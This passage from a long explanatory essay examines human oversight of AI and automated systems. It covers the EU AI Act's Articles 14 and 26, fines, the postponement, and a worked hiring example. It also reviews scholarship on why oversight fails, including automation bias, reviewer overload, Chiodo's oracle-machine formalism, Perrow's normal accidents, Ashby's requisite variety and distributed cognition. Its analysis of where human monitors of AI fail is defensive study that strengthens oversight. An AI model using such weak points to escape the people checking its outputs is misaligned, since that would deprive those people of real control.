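| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspending automatic rejections without losing any applications |

The first three clauses concern what the overseer can perceive and know, and the last two concern what the overseer can do. Together they come close to a legal definition of capability, except that they do not mention time.

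Clause (b) names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But it only requires that overseers can stay aware of the bias, and in experiments, drivers and doctors who knew a system's limits still trusted it too much. The whole list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is sensible, since a stop button is of little use once a program has produced its score, but this wording lets providers argue that they need not do much.

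The article requires a specific number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each checker noticed 40 per cent of false matches, one would let 60 per cent through, and two judging independently would let through 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). If the second checker defers to the first, the extra check adds little. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can do great harm.

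### Who carries each duty

*Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers supply the means of oversight and deployers assign people to use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, those people must have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. For example, a recruiter who can recognise a bad rejection but needs a manager's permission to reverse it has the competence but lacks the authority.

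Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and job applicants have a right to know that such a system is involved in the decision.

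However, the Act does not define "support", and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. It also does not limit how many cases an overseer handles in an hour.

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A corporation with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. When setting the fine, the authorities must consider factors such as the harm done, whether the company was negligent and what precautions it had taken.

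These fines do not apply to an employee who oversees the system, because the employee is not an "operator" as the Act defines the term. A self-employed person who uses a high-risk system at work could be both deployer and overseer, and would then have the deployer's duties.

### The postponement

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because the supporting technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

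Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing model, so an employer could buy an exempt hiring program in 2029 and owe nothing under either article. Many programs change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

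Some products fall outside Article 14. Cars and aircraft have their own EU laws, and the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws, so the article would not apply directly to a system like Tesla's Autopilot. General-purpose coding agents are also not covered by name, since they are not on the Annex III list.

The amendment also weakened companies' general duty to train staff. They previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the stricter requirement for overseers in Article 26 has not changed.

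### Twenty seconds per application

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. A program scores them and recommends rejecting 900. A recruiter must confirm each rejection and has five hours to do so, or 20 seconds per rejection.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a person make the decision does not stop the employer's program from being high-risk, because adding a person does not change what a system is for. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a program that ranks applications, which stays high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire. Programs that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people, and scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling. McCann FitzGerald's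 *Employment Spotlight* lists CV filtering among the uses the rules cover.

Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a required driving licence, if the screen shows where the program looked, but it is not enough to judge whether ten years in another industry make up for a missing qualification. If that judgement takes three minutes, reviewing all 900 rejections would take 45 hours. Without that time, the recruiter could override the program but could not work out which rejections to override, and the employer would struggle to show that it had provided the "necessary support".

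The provider could help by stating a minimum reading time in its instructions, which the employer would then have to follow. The employer could also have the recruiter spend the five hours reading a random sample of 100 rejected applications properly. The sample could reveal that the program was mishandling career breaks, but it would not protect the other 800 people unless somebody then went back to their applications.

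Companies also need evidence that their oversight works. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart only shows who has the job. Training records and logs show more, but even a complete log of the recruiter's decisions can mislead, because it doesn't show how many of the program's mistakes the recruiter missed. If the recruiter correctly reverses nine of the 900 rejections, the log looks the same whether the program made nine mistakes and the recruiter caught them all, or it made 45 and the recruiter missed four out of five.

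To tell these situations apart, the employer has to know how many mistakes the program made. Experienced recruiters could read a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, and the employer could compare their decisions with the results of the normal process. Or the employer could add invented applications that the program wrongly rejects and count how many the recruiter catches. If the recruiter catches 10 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 10 and 34 per cent, so even a fairly small test can reveal weak oversight. The employer would also need to count the correct decisions that the recruiter reversed, because somebody who reverses everything will catch every mistake.

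A European standard might require a test like this, though the Act does not explicitly do so. The draft, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes sections on reaction times, overload and testing for automation bias. DIN's deadline for public comments was 7 October 2026. If the EU formally adopts the standard, providers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying both articles.

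European data protection law already restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score sold by the German company SCHUFA could itself count as an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender formally made the choice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* treats this as a case in which the human's role had shrunk to monitoring. A court could take the same view of a recruiter who confirms almost every rejection within 20 seconds, and it could do so before December 2027 because data protection law already applies.

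### Whether the law expects too much of people

Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests they mostly cannot, such as judge how reliable an algorithm's advice is and correct its biases. He also argued that these policies do harm, because having a human overseer makes it easier for an agency to justify using a bad algorithm and to avoid answering for it.

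Green wants to make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

The AI Act goes partway in this direction. It gives providers duties to meet before they sell a system and makes deployers responsible for the overseer's training and authority. But it does not require the evidence Green calls for. Among the systems listed in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only the biometric ones, so the maker of a hiring program checks its own compliance.

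Green's general claim about human ability is also open to challenge. Many radiologists work well with AI, and human reviewers in Michigan seem to have prevented some false accusations of fraud. These cases give reason to doubt that oversight always fails, but they do not weaken his proposal to require a test of each oversight arrangement.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are the hardest to supervise, because people trust them more and notice fewer of their failures. It says Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The first criticism goes too far, since Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, but the second is fairer, because it offers no remedy beyond awareness. An accurate system does make fewer mistakes, though, so a less attentive overseer may still let fewer through.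 If a program's error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent and the share of errors the overseer catches falls from 60 to 20 per cent, mistakes get through in 1.6 per cent of cases instead of 4 per cent.

Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap" in how lawmakers combine people and machines, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, and so adds a person. But the combination creates new problems. A recruiter may be excellent at understanding an unusual career, for example, but cannot use this skill if the screen shows only a name and a score. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and machine as one system, and they look for lessons in how governments regulate railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

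They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final version addresses part of their criticism. It requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, a rule with no binding equivalent in the draft, and it gives duties to both the maker and the user of the system. But it still divides responsibility for the joint system between two companies, and neither has to test the machine, the recruiter and the workload together.

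*AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece for The Next Web, makes the more practical complaint that nobody explains how companies should carry out or enforce oversight, or who the overseer should be. The complaint is unfair about enforcement, since the Act provides for large fines. The complaint about method will remain valid until the standard and the guidelines are finished.

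### Counting the questions a machine asks

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Maurice Chiodo and colleagues, argues that the law fails to distinguish between very different arrangements for human oversight. The paper borrows the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause and ask an outside source for an answer. In the paper's version, the outside source is a person.

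They count only "real" questions, meaning those for which different answers can lead to different results. The power to stop the program does not count. This gives three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real questions | Mathematical equivalent | In hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A total function, which the person cannot change | The recruiter accepts the program's shortlist or scraps it |
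| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final result | A many-one reduction | The program presents ranked candidates and the recruiter chooses |
| Involved interaction | Several, possibly without limit | A Turing reduction | The program keeps asking, for instance whether a foreign degree is equivalent or a career break matters |

The researchers argue that trivial monitoring cannot count as "effective" oversight under Article 14. Clause (d) supports this view because it requires that the overseer can override or reverse an output, and a person who can only stop the program cannot change its answer.

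They also recommend involved interaction as the arrangement with the greatest potential for safety. This is less convincing, because the number of questions measures how much influence a person could have, and the person may not use it well. Software testers who had approved dozens of an agent's requests became less likely to refuse a dangerous one. The researchers accept that long interactions can cause fatigue. They also point out that a program could, in theory, replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of every combination of answers. That list would have more than a million entries (2²⁰), too many for anyone to read. Arrangements that can produce the same results in theory may therefore require very different things of a person.

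To the mathematics they add a list of five places where oversight can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They based the list on ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022 and compared it with earlier research. When the recruiter has 20 seconds per application, the failure is mainly in the workflow, although it might look like the recruiter's own.

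They argue that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for what it does. When a program asks a person many questions, each question reveals something about how the program is reaching its result. But the person's answers become part of the calculation, so it is hard to tell whether the person or the machine caused a bad outcome. If the person only approves the result at the end, it is clear who approved it but not how the program reached it.

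Good records could soften this trade-off. If a program asked the recruiter 20 questions, an investigator could rerun the program, changing one answer at a time. But this could miss answers that matter only in combination, and there are 190 possible pairs. Changing an early answer might also lead the program to ask a new question, and nobody could be sure how the recruiter would have answered it.

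Knowing who approved a decision also does not settle who deserves blame for it. A recruiter who approves an unexplained score is easy to identify but, without the explanation, may not have known enough to be culpable. Chiodo and his colleagues recognise this danger. Their trade-off is therefore mainly about how easily an investigator can trace a decision to a person, which is only the first step in deciding who is to blame.

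They suggest that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had inhaled asbestos at several companies, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords divided liability according to how much each employer had added to the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed that approach for mesothelioma, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible employer. Dividing liability would also be harder for AI, because a court can estimate years of exposure to asbestos but has no obvious unit for comparing a recruiter's answers with a programmer's choices.

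### Who pays when oversight fails

The employer in the hiring example could face a fine under Article 26 if it gave its recruiter too little time. The provider could also face a fine if the program hid information the recruiter needed.

The recruiter is exempt from these fines, but the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining or dismissing them, and national laws on negligence and crime still apply. The paperwork could help the recruiter if workload figures and failed tests show that nobody could have done the job, or count against them if a signed training record shows that they knew about automation bias and ignored it.

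A fine doesn't compensate the applicant, who would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive would probably not help, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or lost income alone.

The directive matters much more when a machine injures somebody. It applies to products, including AI and other software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. As in the Tesla case, a manufacturer is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a patient might use a breach of it to support a claim against the maker of a diagnostic program.

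The directive also limits what a manufacturer gains by blaming the overseer. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the other party under national law. In the Key Largo case, such a rule would have made Tesla liable for the whole $129 million in compensatory damages, not only its 33 per cent share, and Tesla would have had to pursue McGee for the rest. The rule protects the victim from bearing the loss if the less wealthy party cannot pay, however the blame is divided.

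Since January 2026, under a California law called AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

A company sued in California can therefore no longer argue that the machine acted by itself, but it can still argue that the overseer should have stopped the machine. A manufacturer can also argue this under the European directive, but doing so will not reduce what it owes the victim.

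## Why one person cannot take in a whole system

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to understand what a high-risk system can and cannot do. Some critics doubt that even the best-trained person could do this for a large system. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen point out that the "loop" includes sensors, data, software and machinery, and argue that no single human can understand and oversee all of it.

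Their complaint is that the system's scale doesn't match the operator's. An operator works in one place for a few hours and can attend to only a few things at once. Psychologists often estimate that a person can hold about four unconnected items in mind. But the system's behaviour comes from a great many parts that affect one another, mostly out of the operator's sight, and these effects can take anywhere from milliseconds to years.

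Leins and Kaspersen give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of a nuclear attack was a false alarm. They write that he had 30 minutes, while today's automated systems decide in milliseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and a program that trades shares once a millisecond can make 250 trades in that time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, cite high-frequency trading as a case where no human is fast enough to intervene.

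Other changes are too slow to notice. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how an organisation can drift for years towards a state in which one small slip causes a disaster. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives an example in which managers keep adding written procedures because this is quick and cheap. Eventually nobody has time to find all the procedures that apply to a job, and staff routinely break some of them. An operator who joins at that point has never seen the organisation work any other way.

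### Counting the connections

A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. An engineer who spent a minute on each pair would need 45 minutes for the small system and about four years of eight-hour working days for the large one.

Accidents often involve three or four faults at once, and a system of 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. SINTEF calls this the combinatorial problem. One standard method of risk analysis examines a single component at a time, so it can miss accidents in which several faults interact.

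These totals overstate the difficulty, because engineers can build a system out of modules, groups of parts that affect the rest only through a few controlled connections. Suppose the 1,000 parts form 100 modules of ten. Each module has 45 internal pairs, which makes 4,500 across all the modules, and the modules form 4,950 pairs with each other. The total is 9,450, less than 2 per cent of the original number. A person in charge of one module needs to know its 45 pairs and what can come in from outside.

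Leveson and colleagues explain that the designers of air traffic control divided the airspace into sectors, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one to the next. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart that they have time to correct a mistake.

This only helps if the modules are separate. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami, because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three new oil plugs. The engines were designed to be separate, but the same maintenance job had connected them. At Three Mile Island, too, a leak had probably connected the plant's water equipment to the air lines that worked its valves.

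### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after writing a paper on Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents are common.

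Perrow blamed a combination of two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily follow. Feedback makes this worse. For instance, a cooling system that keeps a tank at a steady temperature also hides a fault that is heating the tank, until the cooling reaches its limit.

The other property is tight coupling, which means the system has little slack. A change in one part quickly forces changes in others, and nobody has time to improvise. A factory that keeps no spare stock is tightly coupled to its suppliers, because one late delivery can stop production.

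Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling call for opposite forms of control. In a complex system, the people closest to the problem need freedom to investigate and improvise, because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen event. In a tightly coupled system, everyone has to respond quickly and in coordination, so a central authority must decide beforehand what each person will do.

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
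|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Centralise (a railway) | Centralise and decentralise at once (a nuclear plant) |
| **Loose coupling** | Either will work (most factories) | Decentralise (a university) |

Perrow concluded that no organisation can do both at once, so a system that needs both will eventually have an accident, however good its operators are. He recommended making such systems simpler or giving them more slack. If neither was possible and an accident could be catastrophic, he thought society should abandon the system. He included existing nuclear power plants among the systems to abandon.

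The theory leaves out many disasters. Perrow himself excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he attributes to bad management. Fukushima's owner admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

SINTEF also applies the theory to a collision between two trains at Åsta, Norway, in 2000. A single-track railway is tightly coupled, because trains heading towards each other cannot swerve, but its interactions are mostly simple. One error was enough to cause the crash. The line had no automatic system to stop a train that passed a red signal, and the traffic controllers had no effective way to reach the crews. One person could easily understand the danger, and several people had warned of it.

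### Accidents in which every part works

Perrow wrote about accidents caused by combinations of failures, but an accident can also happen when nothing has failed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after its landing legs unfolded during the descent and jolted their sensors, as engineers knew they would. The programmers had been told that a signal from these sensors meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson and colleagues point out that the legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified.

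Some writers describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and nobody can find it by examining the parts. An engineer can test how reliably a valve opens and closes, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to. An operator may therefore know every component and still not know how the system will behave.

People's decisions can combine in the same way. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Leveson and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who found that different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could be correct from that person's point of view, but none of these people knew how their decisions would interact with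 the others'.

Dekker's advice to ask why an action made sense at the time rests on a principle called local rationality. People's reasoning is "local" because each person sees only part of the system. Dekker drew on the economist Herbert Simon, who had argued that people, working with limited information, look for a good enough solution because they cannot work out the best one.

The principle doesn't mean people usually decide well. Leveson and colleagues note that operators who ignore a procedure sometimes prevent an accident and sometimes cause one. The information needed to tell these cases apart is usually available only afterwards.

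### How much a controller has to know

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of the theory of control systems, stated the problem mathematically in 1956. By "variety" he meant the number of different states something can be in. According to his law of requisite variety, if D different disturbances can affect a system and its controller has R different responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 100 kinds of fault and five responses, at least 20 outcomes remain. If only one outcome is acceptable, the operator can achieve it for at most five of the 100 kinds of fault.

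This is a problem for an overseer who has only two buttons, "approve" and "reject". But the law assumes that the same response to two different faults always produces different outcomes, and a designer can often build a system in which it doesn't. For example, a good stop button brings a machine to the same safe state whatever has gone wrong.

Leveson and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. The sailor doesn't need to understand the whole operation, because the aircraft can almost always fly round safely and try again. Dulac and colleagues similarly point out that lifeboats are useful even though nobody can predict every way a ship might sink.

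Some systems have no such safe state. The pilots of Flight 447, for example, could not stop their aircraft in mid-air. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues report several near misses of this kind. The pilot cannot see enough of the traffic to prevent this, so airports have to change their procedures or runways.

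Ashby and Roger Conant added in 1970 that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. For a person, that model is a mental picture of how the system works and what it is doing. The crew at Three Mile Island believed the reactor had too much water, and their actions would have made sense if it had. The model can be incomplete as long as it includes what matters for the decision, so a driver can brake for a pedestrian without knowing how the engine works.

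### What a person can imagine

The philosopher Günther Anders thought that people's imagination and feelings were also too limited to keep up with what their machines could do. In a 1957 essay on nuclear weapons, which the website Aphelis quotes, he wrote that "we are unable to conceive what we can construct". He did not think political leaders were any better at this than anyone else.

Two years later Anders began writing to Claude Eatherly, an American airman who had taken part in the bombing of Hiroshima at the age of 26. Eatherly had flown the Straight Flush ahead of the bomber to check the weather, and had given the go-ahead. FAI's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026) observes that his tasks that day differed little from those on his earlier flights.

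In his first letter to Eatherly, published in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), Anders wrote that technology can use people "like screws in a machine" for acts whose effects they cannot see or imagine, and would not approve of if they could. Such people, he wrote, become "guiltlessly guilty". Anders also thought that remorse could not grow to match the harm. He told Eatherly that it is hard enough to come to terms with hurting one person, and that nobody can repent for 200,000.

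After the war Eatherly attempted suicide, forged a cheque and held up shops without taking any money. Anders interpreted the crimes as a plea for someone to recognise his guilt. But the story is weak evidence for a general theory. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, a review of three books about him, ranked *Burning Conscience* the worst, and in 1964 the journalist William Bradford Huie disputed much of the account of his remorse. Anders himself contrasted Eatherly with the radar operator on the bomber, who said that for him "it was just a bigger bomb".

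Anders's argument does not depend on how Eatherly felt, because few people would claim they can picture 200,000 deaths. But it concerns a different limit from Perrow's, since Eatherly did his job correctly, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood their machine. A person can also know that a number is enormous, and act on that knowledge, without being able to feel it. If Eatherly did not realise what part he was playing, as the book's foreword suggests, this may have had more to do with what his superiors told him than with the limits of his imagination.

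Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies people and machines, argued in 2023 that we expect a single person to be at the centre of a system because each of us experiences the world as one mind with definite boundaries. This leads us to tell stories in which a person at the centre of events makes things happen, and we think about machines in the same way. Hancock suggests that researchers should study people and technology in combination, since the individual may no longer be the right focus. He also notes that automated systems don't have to work at a human pace.

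Hancock presents the argument as a provocation and does not test it experimentally. The argument could help explain why engineers look for one operator to put in charge and why newspapers look for one to blame. But focusing on one person can still be right, even if the habit has a suspicious origin. Petrov, for example, was one person in the right place, and he recognised a false alarm that the machine could not.

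### Knowledge held by a crew

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins (1995) accepts that one mind holds very little, but argues that it doesn't have to hold everything. He studied how airline pilots manage their speed before landing. As the aircraft slows, the crew extends flaps and slats on the wings in stages, and each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight.

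To find these speeds, the crew looks up the weight, takes out a card with the right figures and moves small markers, called bugs, around the edge of the speed dial. After that, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is above or below a marker. This is easier than remembering or calculating the speeds, and the other pilot can check it.

Hutchins concluded that a cockpit's mental abilities can be very different from those of the people in it. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) call this distributed cognition, and argue that some thinking takes place outside any one person's head. On this view, asking whether the captain understands the whole aircraft is a bit like asking whether one accountant knows every figure in a company's books.

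A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that Hutchins's approach still does not fully describe how pilots and cockpit work together. One crew member knowing something is also not enough. On Flight 447, the monitoring pilot noticed the climb, but his colleague was flying the aircraft.

The same thing can happen across an industry. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had recognised the danger at Three Mile Island more than a year before the accident, but the operators in the control room were never told.

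### Displays that show more than parts

Designers can also make a system easier to take in by changing what its displays show. Rasmussen proposed describing a plant at several levels, from its purpose, through the flow of energy and materials, down to individual pumps and valves. He and the engineer Kim Vicente argued that a display should show all these levels and how they are connected. An operator could then notice a problem in the flow of energy and trace it down to the faulty valve.

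Three Mile Island shows why this could help. The crew had readings for the water's pressure and temperature. Whether water boils depends on both, but no instrument combined them. After the accident, regulators required plants to install a meter that shows how close the water is to boiling, because an operator might not think to put the separate readings together.

Hutchins applied a similar idea to aircraft. According to UC San Diego, his team designed a cockpit display to make important differences in meaning easy to see, and tested it against the Boeing 747-400's display in a NASA simulator.

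A display still depends on its designer knowing which relationships matter, and on sensors that measure the right things. Somebody had to realise, for example, that the boiling point was worth showing. It is hard to design for events that nobody has foreseen, which are the ones Perrow worried about most.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers answered Perrow by looking for organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, among others, and called these high-reliability organisations. Staff in such organisations pay attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations and check one another's work. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them.

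These organisations also seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma. They have a clear chain of command, but in a crisis the people on the spot make the decisions. Everyone has had the same training, so they can act separately and stay coordinated.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that this refutes Perrow, because they think the researchers chose easier cases. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers gave it slack, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", but Perrow was concerned with systems that nobody fully understands. The researchers also selected organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show that the organisations' habits caused those records.

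Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. They also criticise Roberts's test, which counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. They object that almost any organisation still operating would pass this test.

The research shows that a group can manage work that no member could manage alone, at least when the technology is stable and familiar. It gives less reason to expect this when the technology changes every few months.

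### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. But in more than 60 years nobody had set off a nuclear weapon by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining and chemical plants, which he ranked as less prone to such accidents, have killed many people. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

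The accident rates do not completely refute Perrow, since he never claimed that normal accidents were frequent. But his theory is very hard to test, because it predicts an accident sooner or later without giving a date or a rate.

Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow treated backup equipment as the only way to improve safety. They agree that backups add complexity and can make people overconfident, but argue that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. This is somewhat unfair to Perrow, who himself recommended simplifying and loosening systems. He and Leveson's group actually disagree about how often engineers can make such changes without giving up the system's purpose.

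The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its terms badly. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that even Perrow's main example does not fit, because management failures, especially failures to pass on information, can explain it. *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, supports him. It suggests that if the operators had known about earlier failures of the same valve, they might have closed it.

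Hopkins is persuasive about Three Mile Island, since the supervisor at Davis-Besse diagnosed the same fault. Hopkins also observes that Perrow wanted to take the blame off front-line operators, and that an explanation based on management does this equally well.

*Unsafe at any AUC* extends the criticism to other disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It argues that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures stopped organisations from acting. But a warning is easier to recognise after the accident. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing flights to go ahead despite a possible problem with a critical component. Somebody knew about each problem, but predicting which one would destroy a shuttle was much harder.

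### Which limits come from the job

We can separate human limits from badly designed jobs by imagining the same person in a changed job. The bridge of the ferry at Zeebrugge had no light to show whether the bow doors were shut. With one, the captain could have seen the danger at a glance. The controllers at Åsta needed a way to reach the trains, and a recruiter with 20 seconds per application needs more time. None of these people had to understand a whole system to prevent the harm.

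Other limits would remain in any job. People take a fraction of a second to react, lose concentration when little happens, and cannot work through billions of combinations or emotionally grasp 200,000 deaths. Training and good displays help only a little. But these limits are much the same for everybody, so designers can anticipate them. For example, replacing the operator with a better one will not help if a system needs a response within ten milliseconds.

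Wood and Rebera distinguish AI systems that people cannot understand in practice, because there are too many connections to check, from those that nobody can understand even in principle with present knowledge. They place most systems that learn from large amounts of data in both groups. A bigger team could check more connections, but it still could not explain a system that no expert understands. Developers may also retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has finished examining the old version.

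People can sometimes correct a system they don't understand. Wood and Rebera imagine a program that flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons nobody can discover. A security officer who looks at the video can see that the man has no weapon and let him go. If the same program controls a weapon that fires by itself, the officer may have no chance to look at the video before it fires.

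## Does "not able" imply "not to blame"?

An operator who cannot take in a whole system may still be able to stop one particular fault. Any excuse therefore has to concern the fault that did the harm. The argument from inability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they could have known of the danger and could have done something about it.
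2. This operator could not have known of the danger, or could not have done anything about it.
3. So this operator does not deserve blame for failing to prevent the harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 combines the knowledge and control conditions for blame, which many philosophers accept in some form. Devitt (2022), writing about civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, also requires the person to have been free to decide. After an accident, people mostly argue about premise 2. It is clearly true of the remote operator whose connection had dropped but clearly false of McGee, who only had to look up.

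The same inability supports an argument about the safety of the system:

1. An operator is a safeguard against a fault only if they could notice it, understand it and correct it in time.
2. This operator could not.
3. So this operator was not a safeguard against this fault.

Evidence that excuses the operator usually also shows that the safeguard was missing. If a hospital defends its nurse by proving that nobody could have spotted the chatbot's error, it also proves that its check on the chatbot did not work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls an arrangement "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need.

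There are exceptions. A heart attack excuses an otherwise capable pilot, but it does not show that the airline's other flights lacked a safeguard.

### Relying on one person for two jobs

Companies and governments often want an operator both to prevent harm and to answer for it. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that when somebody will bear the consequences of a mistake, that person has a reason to keep mistakes rare, and the public has more reason to trust the system.

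If the operator of an automated system could have stopped it from causing harm, the company had a real safeguard that failed, and it may be fair to blame the operator. If the operator could not have stopped the harm, blaming them is unfair, and the company never had the protection it was counting on. A company therefore cannot consistently tell regulators that a person was in control if it gave that person a job nobody could do.

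The threat of blame also works only on things a person can change. It may persuade a safety driver to put a phone away, but it will not help a nurse catch an error that isn't visible, and mostly gives the nurse a reason to hide mistakes. Fining the hospital gives its managers a reason to change the job.

Many operators can catch some faults but not others. A recruiter who notices 60 per cent of wrongful rejections is a real but partial safeguard, and the employer still has to plan for the other 40 per cent.

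### Exceptions to the argument

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time and still deserve blame, because they chose to drink before driving. Devitt allows for such cases, holding that a person who lacked information is not to blame unless their own actions kept them from having it. Vasquez, for example, looked up too late to prevent the crash, but she had started the show well before that.

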